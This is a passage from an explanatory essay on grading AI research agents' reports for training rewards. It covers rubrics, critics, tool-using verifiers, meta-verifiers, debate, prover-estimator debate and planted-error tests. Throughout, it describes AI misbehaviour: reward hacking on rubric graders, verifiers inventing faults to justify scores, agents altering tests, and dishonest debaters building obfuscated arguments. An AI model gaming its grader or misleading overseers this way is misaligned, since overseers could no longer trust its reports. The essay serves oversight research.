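where G is the number of attempts. Among four reports, one that beats the other three earns 1, and one that beats two of them earns 0.67. A judge that scored the reports separately might have given all four 70. The disadvantage is the number of comparisons, which is 6 for four reports and 120 for 16.

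Motwani and colleagues tested this on short stories, with a frozen copy of the untrained model as the judge. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a fiction benchmark, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on separate scores did so in 57.5%. Training on comparisons may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also introduced its judging criteria one at a time.

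A judge that has to choose a winner can report a difference between equally good answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was less than 0.4 points out of ten, yet they still picked winners when comparing them. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 pairs. It took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. These are old models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so a current model comparing less similar reports should be more consistent. Running each comparison in both orders cancels a preference for the first position, but not a preference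 for longer answers.

A win rate also doesn't measure whether a report is good, because the best of four bad reports still gets a reward of 1. This is acceptable in training, where the aim is to move the agent towards its better attempts, but a laboratory can't use win rates to decide which reports to act on.

### Splitting the score into requirements

A rubric is a list of separate requirements, each with a weight. A judge model decides whether the report meets each one, and the score is the share of the total weight that the report earns:

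r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of requirement j, and cⱼ is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Partial credit matters most when a task is too hard for the agent to complete. Suppose the task is to replicate a published experiment, and a correct replication must meet 14 requirements, such as using the right data, training the right kind of model and measuring the right quantity. Four attempts meet 3, 5, 5 and 7 of them. A pass/fail grader gives all four a 0, so the agent learns nothing from them. If the grader instead gives equal credit for each requirement met, the attempts score 0.21, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.50, and training can favour the best one.

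With a pass/fail grader, an agent could go a long time without a success. If an attempt has a 60% chance of meeting each of 14 requirements, independently of the others, it meets them all with probability 0.6¹⁴, or about one in 1,300. With 16 attempts at each task, only about one task in 80 would produce a pass. The number of requirements met would vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 1.8, so giving partial credit would produce a training signal on nearly every task. Partial credit doesn't help if the agent is so weak that every attempt meets none of the requirements.

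A rubric score can also be too generous. An experiment with one misplaced minus sign might meet 13 of the 14 requirements and score 0.93, even though the error makes its result meaningless. To prevent this, a builder can give critical requirements more weight or make them compulsory. Lambert's sample rubric separates hard rules, which an answer must satisfy, from softer principles. But making every requirement compulsory would turn the rubric back into a pass/fail test.

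*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with single scores by training copies of a small model on medical questions. For each question, a language model wrote seven to 20 requirements and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The table shows the trained models' scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

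| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A single score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A single score, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A new experiment has no reference answer, so 32.0% is probably the fairest guide to what a rubric could do for research reports. That is still well above 23.9%. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. In the three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and chose an overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found this slightly better than adding up weights, but a sum shows more clearly why a report lost marks. They also found that one generic rubric for all questions worked worse than a rubric for each question.

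Training with rubrics sometimes produces only small gains. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that in a training run on instructions with about seven requirements each, the average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. Rubrics can also be combined with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone.

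The requirements still need a competent judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on medical answers with the majority verdict of three leading models. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% of requirements, GPT-4o-mini 10.3%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B 37.1%. Strong and weak judges made similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a requirement, implied what was required without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic. A requirement such as "controls for document length and reports every run" makes such mistakes more likely, so a builder should split it in two.

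Even a grader whose verdicts are all correct will miss problems that its rubric doesn't cover. Listing every way a report could mislead is harder than listing what a good one should contain. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% went to requirements to be correct or to leave something out. They had a panel of leading models compare medical answers from a model trained with the stronger judge against those from the original model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate.

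### Looking for faults before scoring

A critic is a model that searches for faults without a list of requirements. It might report that the documents removed in the flattery experiment were unusually long, even though nobody wrote a requirement about length. The grader then bases its score on the faults the critic found. OpenAI built an early critic, CriticGPT, in 2024 to help people find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. It found real bugs but also reported some that didn't exist.

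Repetition helps a critic more than it helps a grader that only gives scores. If one search has a 30% chance of finding the length problem, eight independent searches have a 94% chance of finding it at least once, since 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94. Eight scores would usually be averaged, so one low score would hardly affect the result. But eight searches also produce eight sets of imaginary faults. And if the critic can't determine why length matters, its chance of finding the problem stays at zero however often it searches.

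A second model therefore has to check each reported fault, as the two sides of a debate check each other's claims. Each search requires one long reading, and each reported fault requires a short check. A high score still means only that the two models found no faults.

### Checking with tools

If the flattery report describes the removed documents as ordinary in length, a critic that only reads the report may accept that. A checker with tools can open the data and measure the documents. It can also rerun code, look up cited papers and repeat calculations. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such graders, defines them as systems that reach a verdict by making explicit checks and using the results, so merely repeating an overall score doesn't count.

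*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works with Sauron, a grader built at Scale AI. One model investigates the final state of the agent's files and the record of its actions, and it must cite a source for each fact it relies on. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and another model accepts the verdict only if the confirmed claims support it. In one test, a user asked an agent to update a spending report, and the agent said it had. But Sauron found that the saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, while the account data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48.

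Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks with 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of unmet requirements that a grader finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are right. Sauron had an F1 of 0.96 and cost $298, while a judge that read only the agent's final response had an F1 of 0.65 and cost $76. Another grader had access to the agent's files and records but reached only 0.52, so access alone was not enough. In a separate test, Sauron detected 97% of deliberately inserted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions.

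At these prices, grading 1,000 reports would cost about $3,000 with Sauron and $760 with the judge that only reads. Both figures are probably too low, because a two-day research project leaves a much longer record than these tasks did. Rerunning experiments would add to the cost, and if the flattery experiment trained several models, repeating it in full could cost as much as the original project. A cheaper checker would recompute the results from saved outputs and repeat the training only for a small random sample of reports.

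Sauron disagreed with people on 65 of the 2,586 requirements. In 62 of those cases, they disagreed about how to read the requirement, not about the evidence. Most often, Sauron applied the literal wording where people thought the work was good enough overall. Better tools can't settle such disagreements, but clearer requirements might.

The grader also shouldn't let the agent define success. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model that lists a task's requirements never sees the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't persuade it to accept an easier goal. A check that crashes or can't run never counts as a pass. The grader was tested on 36 computer tasks on which some attempts had failed. It had to pick a successful attempt from five for each task, and it did so for 30 tasks. A grader that used the same model but only read the records of the attempts succeeded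 on 24, and most of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best published result for reading records alone, which used a different model, is about 28 tasks, so the advantage of running checks may be smaller than six tasks.

Coding benchmarks use a similar arrangement. In *sudo L7* (2026), which tests coding agents, the grader, GPT-6 Sol, reads the record of the agent's session and runs the code itself. It uses test results as evidence, never as the score. The rubric is placed in the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished, and the grader can see whether the agent altered the tests.

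An ordinary program is often a better checker than a model with tools. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 recorded attempts at computer tasks. The program agreed with people on 113 and the model on 95, mainly because the program could read the exact state of the software while the model worked from screenshots. A model's tools also have to give it the relevant evidence. *PIPer* (2025) trained a model to write scripts for setting up software, with a judge that predicted what each script would do. Replacing the judge with an agent that could explore the software's files made no noticeable difference, possibly because reading files doesn't show what will happen when a script runs.

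### Training a grader on expert verdicts

All the graders described so far can use an existing model with suitable instructions. Lambert thinks developers already train leading models so heavily for judging that this is usually enough, unless the task depends on private data. Specialists' verdicts on a laboratory's own reports are one example. Reinforcement learning can also teach a judge when to use tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to train judges that write and run code before giving a verdict.

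The fullest published example of a trained grader comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to write proofs in ordinary language. A proof has no final answer for a script to check, and even when a problem does have one, a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one.

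Next they trained a verifier, which lists a proof's faults and then scores it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own score and s is the mathematician's. If it gave 0.5 to a proof the mathematician had scored 1, its reward was 0.5. Because the reward depended only on the scores, the verifier could invent a fault to justify the right score for a flawed proof and still get the full reward.

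To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on mathematicians' scores of the verifier's criticisms. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a correct score with worthless criticism received no reward. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of this increase could come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier scores highly, even if they are no better.

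The third model, the prover, writes a proof and then an assessment of it. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-assessment).

The verifier scores both the proof and the prover's assessment of it. A worthless proof earns 0 if the prover calls it perfect, and 0.24 if the prover correctly explains why it fails. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The prover therefore gains something by admitting a failure, but much more by fixing it. A research agent could have a similar incentive to report that an experiment didn't work.

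As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. Shao and colleagues automated most of the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every criticism several times. If enough of the harshest criticisms held up, the proof received their score. If no criticism held up, it received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

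For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and examined each one 64 times, then improved the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Every proof that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 examinations. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier graded those, so this is weaker evidence.

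The method should transfer only partly to research reports. Mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is valid, while specialists may disagree about a report. A proof also contains everything needed to check it, but the evidence against a report may be in a separate data file. Giving full marks when nobody finds a fault is riskier for reports too, because there may be an alternative explanation that neither the grader nor any specialist has thought of. But the meta-verifier would be useful to any laboratory that trains a critic, since a critic that learns only from scores can make up the reasons for the scores it gives.

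### Scoring the flattery report

Suppose the flattery report concludes that removing the documents worked. One model grades the report six times, and the scores average 81. The laboratory then writes a rubric for the project, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use: 1.0 for essential requirements, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Going by the text alone, the judge finds only that the figures lack margins of error.

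A critic then reads the report and flags document length as a possible explanation for the result. It also flags a missing control group, but a second model finds the control group in the appendix and rejects the objection. A checker with tools opens the project's files and finds that the figures are reproducible and that the cited papers say what the report claims. But it also finds that the removed documents were three times as long as the others, and that the report mentions only one of the nine recorded versions of the experiment.

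The remaining requirement is that the test measures flattery rather than only politeness. No tool can check this, so the laboratory asks three models, including one it has trained on specialists' verdicts, to judge it twice each. Four of the six verdicts are favourable, so the report receives two-thirds of the requirement's weight.

| Requirement | Weight | From the text alone | After all checks |
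|---|---|---|---|
| The saved outputs reproduce the figures | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Document length can't explain the result | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| The test measures flattery, not politeness | 1.0 | Met | Met in 4 of 6 gradings |
| The report mentions every version of the experiment | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| The conclusion goes no further than the results | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| The cited papers support the report's claims | 0.7 | Met | Met |
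| The figures have margins of error | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| The report proposes a follow-up experiment | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| **Score out of 100** | | **89** | **42** |

The weights add up to 6.3. The report earns 5.6 of them, or 89%, when it is graded from the text alone, but only 1.0 + 0.67 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.67, or 42%, after the checks. Repeated grading is most useful for the politeness requirement, where a single verdict would move the score by 16 points. If the verdicts are independent, averaging six of them reduces the standard deviation they cause in the score from about 7.5 points to 3.1. Repeating the length measurement would add nothing.

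If another agent's report on the same project also scores 42, the grader can compare the two reports directly, once in each order, to decide which is better. The score doesn't reflect whether the question was worth asking, because none of these checks measures that.

The agent could have raised its score to 68 with the same experiment by mentioning all nine versions and naming document length as a possible explanation. That would have met two more requirements, with a combined weight of 1.6. Admitting these things could not have raised its score with the text-only grader, which had already given it full marks for both requirements.

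## Dividing a judgement that no single grader can make

The gradings of the flattery report differed on whether its test measures flattery or only politeness. Averaging more gradings wouldn't correct a shared mistake, so the laboratory can look for smaller questions that a grader can answer reliably. It can split the question into parts and combine the answers, or have two models argue until they reach a point that a judge can settle.

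### Splitting the question

Suppose the test consists of 200 conversations in which a user says something false, and a scoring model rates each reply for flattery from 0 to 1. Removing the documents lowered the average score by 0.15. The grader can't tell from the report why the score fell, so it gives four questions to assistant models.

| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much does agreeing with the user raise a reply's score, if the tone stays the same? | 0.3 |
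| How much does a warm tone raise the score, if the reply still corrects the user? | 0.2 |
| How often did the model agree with the user before and after the removal? | 50%, then 40% |
| How often was its tone warm before and after? | 80%, then 20% |

The assistants answer the questions about scores by rewriting replies and rescoring them, and they answer the other questions by counting. The grader then combines the answers. Less agreement lowered the average by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, and a cooler tone lowered it by 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. Four-fifths of the apparent improvement came from tone, so the report doesn't meet the requirement. If an assistant can't answer its question, it can split that question in the same way.

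Recursive reward modelling trains assistants to help people evaluate work. One assistant might learn to rewrite replies without changing their content, and another to spot when a reply agrees with a false statement. These jobs are simple enough for people to score. People then use the assistants to score research reports, and the research agent trains on those scores. Once it is good enough, the agent can help people evaluate something harder, such as a whole research programme.

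Amplification trains a model on the combined answers of several copies of itself, and the gains can multiply with each round. If every question splits into four, the model learns to do alone what four copies did together. Four copies of the improved model can then do the work of 16 original ones, and after another round of training, four copies can do the work of 64.

Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 64 small answers all being right, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 64 are right is only 53%.

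### Arguing over the answer

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one model defends the work and another attacks it. Here, the defender says the flattery score fell because the model agreed with fewer false statements. The critic replies that the score mostly reflects tone. When the defender denies that tone matters, the critic produces two replies to the same user that make the same correction, a warm one that scores 0.6 and a curt one that scores 0.4. The judge only has to read the two short replies and check their scores.

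The defender may answer that this pair is an exception. The dispute is then about how many of 50 such pairs show the same difference, which a script can count. The judge never has to work out what might be wrong with the test, because that is the critic's job.

Debate might help a judge that is weaker than the debaters, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. If each round splits an argument in half and continues with the disputed half, 20 rounds narrow an argument of about a million steps to a single step for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues proved that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge can decide questions whose full arguments are far too long for it to read.

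Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer to a judge who hears no opposing argument.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems and other people judged. They had found ways to prevent several kinds of cheating. For example, to stop a debater from changing the meaning of an ambiguous claim, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes the claim. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant. Because the copy was saved before the rest of the debate, it can't tailor its answer to what happened since.

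They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake, but neither knows where. For example, suppose a quick test shows that a very large number isn't prime, and a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number, which is much harder than showing that it isn't prime.

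A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its own mistake is. It picks a supporting claim that is true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. Then it defends that claim in the same way. In Barnes and Christiano's formal logic version, each round doubles the number of steps, and exactly one step is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, so an honest critic can only say that one of them must be wrong.

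A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of 1,024 steps, insisting that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge has only that claim, the long argument, and a step that looks fine on inspection. In the honest physics arguments, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect of judges.

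A critic of the flattery report could be in this position if it has seen enough similar experiments to know that the reported effect is too large, but doesn't know which of several hundred steps in the analysis went wrong. Splitting the question doesn't avoid the problem because, as Barnes explained in the discussion of the post, the split may include questions that the model can't answer, and it can be impossible to tell a good split from a bad one without working through the whole tree.

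Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would find its mistakes, or if it would take many mistakes to overturn it. The other option is for the debaters to write everything out. Brown-Cohen and others proved in 2024 that an honest debater can then win efficiently, but the defender has to provide a complete argument that a person could check, though the judge needs only a small part of it.

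### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the critic has to do. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and bets on whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with the claim that probability belongs to, and human judgement settles the last bet.

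Suppose the prover splits a false claim into eight, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each a probability of 7/8 and still give the original claim a probability of zero, because it knows that the eight can't all be true. If the prover bets that one of the probabilities is too low, it gains 1/8 when that claim is true and loses 7/8 when it is false. Its average gain is

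7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.

The prover gains only if it has more information than the estimator about where the mistake is. In ordinary debate, the critic would have had to guess which claim was false, and would have attacked a true one seven times out of eight.

The estimator could also give false probabilities, such as a low probability for a true claim. The protocol checks each probability against those the estimator gives in the next round, and the prover earns a reward for predicting the direction of any inconsistency. The stakes rise each round, so a prover that exposes a false probability late gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

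An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the right answer to every smaller claim it uses and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100.

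A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original proof of the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. If the assumptions hold and training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly. The prover loses if its argument isn't stable, even when its claim is true, because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable argument for a true claim from an obfuscated argument for a false one. A laboratory that used this protocol would sometimes mark down correct reports, but that is usually safer than rewarding wrong ones.

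The theorem is still far from a training method. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about 17 million for eight. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first complete test of the protocol with reinforcement learning, on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory, but report that the incentives were misaligned in practice.

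### Does debate produce better rewards?

Experiments on simpler forms of debate have had mixed results (recounted in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). In 2018, Irving and colleagues found that debate helped a limited judge classify images. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate could beat consultancy when the judge couldn't see the passage being discussed. Khan and colleagues reported a similar advantage with language models in 2024, but it weakened when the judge could see the passage. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains that year on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to debate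 made judges more accurate, which earlier attempts had not achieved.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of rewards. A strong model answered a question, and a weaker judge had to say whether the answer was correct. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check. The judge saw one of the following:

- the answer alone
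- the answer and the strong model's defence of it (consultancy)
- the answer and a critic's first assessment of it
- a full debate, with a further round of speeches

The critic was free to agree with the answer, and the consultant always defended an answer it had produced itself. Some earlier experiments assigned debaters and consultants a side, which could make consultancy look worse than it is.

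The measure was macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 on correct answers and its F1 on incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything gets a poor score even if most answers are right. The table shows differences in points out of 100.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Full debate compared with consultancy | Critic's assessment compared with answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +18.5 |
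| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, but the differences in the last two were not statistically significant. The logic results are imprecise because there were few puzzles. For the Opus pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the gain over consultancy is about 6 to 26 points.

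Where debate helped, it did so mostly by making judges less likely to approve wrong answers. With Gemini, the share of all verdicts that approved a wrong answer fell from 18.3% under consultancy to 8.3% under debate. In training, approving a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a right one because it rewards the model for bad work.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In one programming problem, the judge on its own tried the examples in the question and approved a faulty program. After the critic pointed out that the program had the wrong minimum for a certain sum, the judge devised a new input and confirmed the fault. In an unsuccessful debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that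 the program handled zero as a special case, and approved it with 99% confidence. In a sample of its correct verdicts, this judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

The second round of speeches rarely changed the verdict. In the pairings where debate helped, verdicts after the critic's first assessment matched those after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. With the Opus models, stopping after that assessment reduced the cost per puzzle from $1.55 to $0.76 with little loss of accuracy. Adding more speech from the defender's side worked less well than adding a critic. In a preliminary test on code, a second consultant produced no clear gain for the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

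The benefit of debate depends heavily on the judge. Simpler instructions for the larger Qwen pairing raised the consultancy score and halved debate's advantage to 7.3 points. With the original instructions and a judge as large as the debaters, the advantage was 3.3 points. Debate was no worse than before, but the stronger judge needed less help. A laboratory that can use its best model as the judge should therefore expect a smaller benefit from debate than one that has to use a weaker model, perhaps because it doesn't trust its best one.

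Five pairings are too few to establish the condition firmly. In the June 2026 rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues add mathematics problems and say that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. The two conditions are compatible, since a judge may need to be capable enough to check a criticism but not so capable that it would have found the fault itself.

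Debate may also work badly on ambiguous tasks. In earlier runs on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved wrong answers 30% of the time when they saw only the answer and 90% of the time after debates. Elasky and colleagues blame the benchmark. They found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, most often instructions that could reasonably be read in more than one way. Requirements for research reports are rarely as clear as instructions for a short program.

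The experiment measured the accuracy of the rewards but didn't train a model on them, so it tests only part of what the debate safety case needs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* covers the training step for mathematics. When researchers trained a single model on a language model's verdicts, the verdicts kept getting more favourable while the model's accuracy rose and then fell. When they trained with debate, the verdicts and the accuracy both improved. Neither experiment used work as open-ended as a research report.

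### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some reports need knowledge from several fields, so no specialist can confirm the conclusion alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses a weaker kind of answer, in which specialists rule out conclusions in their own field. For example, a heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness isn't heart disease.

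Suppose the flattery score could have fallen for one of four reasons: the removal worked, the tone changed, the training data became shorter, or the drop was due to chance. For each report, the laboratory picks one of the four at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is the right explanation. The answer is usually no, and when it is, an agent that chose a wrong explanation has a one-in-three chance of having had it ruled out. Among these reports, an agent that is right 70% of the time will have its explanation ruled out in a third of the other 30%, or 10% of the total.

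The laboratory can reverse this calculation to estimate the agent's accuracy. If there are K options, and a share q of the agent's answers avoid the option that the specialist ruled out, the estimate is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With K = 4 options and q = 0.9, the accuracy A is 0.7. Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the laboratory needs 100 × (1 + (K − 2)/A) of them, or about 386, to match the precision of 100 full answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it would need 7,100.

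Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama simulated the specialists by using questions with known answers. On medical abstracts, the estimate from rule-outs alone was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full answers. They also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. The search changed how the agents worked together but not the models' weights.

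A single rule-out is weak evidence about one report, but a laboratory could still use many rule-outs as rewards. Wrong explanations would lose marks a third of the time and right ones never would, so training would favour the right ones on average. This works only if the list includes the true explanation. If nobody thought of it, the specialists may rule out everything they are asked about, and the formula will give a misleading figure.

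### Ten findings that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to relying on these methods for alignment research. One is that some of the smaller questions still need judgement. In the flattery report, the assistants can measure how much tone affects the score, but someone has to decide whether warm praise counts as flattery when the reply also corrects the user. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about this one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

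They suggest testing whether the parts of a question are easier to judge than the whole, using tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't. If non-specialists reach the specialists' verdict more often after splitting the question, the parts were easier. It may also help to choose and train judges carefully, or to have them deliberate in a structured way, though Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better human judgement will be enough.

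Their other objection is that the answers are correlated, and existing methods have no good way of combining correlated answers. Suppose the agent corrects its test for tone and repeats the experiment on ten models, and each result on its own doubles the odds that the documents cause flattery. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would make the odds 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰). But all ten use the same test, and if the first result guarantees the other nine, the odds are only 2 to 1. The probability that the documents cause flattery is 99.9% in the first case and 67% in the second, though every individual result may be correct in both.

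Most real cases fall between these extremes. Let p be the probability that the test is still faulty, in such a way that the results would look equally good whether or not the documents cause flattery. If the n results are otherwise independent, the odds are

1 / [p + (1 − p)/2ⁿ] to 1.

With p = 10% and ten results, this is 9.9 to 1. With 20 results it is 10 to 1, and more results cannot raise it above that. A grader that checks each result separately and multiplies the odds will overstate them by a factor of about 100 after ten results.

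Copies of one model may also make the same mistake in all ten experiments, and reviewers may all miss it for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related, so comparing papers in pairs won't find every connection.

Barnes and Christiano dealt with a simple form of this problem by making each answer conditional on the previous ones. If one of two claims must be false, a debater can give the first a 50% chance of being true, and the second no chance if the first is true. For the ten experiments, the grader would judge how much the second result adds given the first. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can also express this dependence, because it gives probabilities for combinations of claims. But ten claims have 1,024 combinations, and the factor in the bound on the estimator's size rises to about a billion.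 Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in human judgement as an open problem, and a mistaken belief about which results are independent could be one such error.

One remedy that Bowkis and colleagues discuss is to use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. These help only with dependencies somebody has noticed. Another option is to base the conclusion on fewer papers, but then people have to trust whoever selects them. Bowkis and colleagues would prefer that an agent write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its success would determine the first agent's score. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace, though a mistake that runs through all the original papers could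 survive in the new ones.

In the flattery report, the shared assumption is easy to see, so the grader can examine the test before counting any results. The grader can also give more credit for evidence that doesn't depend on the same test. Suppose the agent builds a second test in a different way, also with a 10% chance of being faulty, and runs five of the ten experiments with each test. If the two tests' faults are independent, each set of five gives odds of 7.8 to 1, and together they give 61 to 1, about six times the odds from running all ten with one test.

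## Testing the grader before training on it

Before training an agent on the grader's scores, the laboratory needs to know how often the grader is wrong and in which direction. It can measure this by comparing the scores with a reference judgement, a slower verdict that the laboratory trusts more. References range from faults that the laboratory has put into reports itself, which are the easiest to obtain, to the outcomes of unpublished research, which are the hardest.

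### Planting errors

The laboratory takes a report that specialists have already approved and deletes the control group from the description of the experiment. A good grader should score the altered report lower. If the laboratory does this to 50 reports and grades both versions, it can measure how many faults the grader misses in the altered copies and how often it wrongly finds fault with the originals.

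The errors planted to test a grader have to be subtle. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers, based on a list of 62 kinds of error. Existing models found the first set of errors so easily that the test was useless. Making the errors harder to find required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The test doesn't count false alarms, but it showed that different models catch surprisingly different errors, which is a reason to use several models in a grader.

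Varying the kind of error also helps. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used numbers that contradict the results, conclusions that reverse a trend, and descriptions that don't match their figures. Some of the errors were visible only in a figure, so a grader that reads only text could not find them. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests an earlier stage of research, using pairs of experiment proposals in which one has a planted flaw. This takes less work than auditing whole papers, and it tests whether a model understands how a change of method would affect the experiment.

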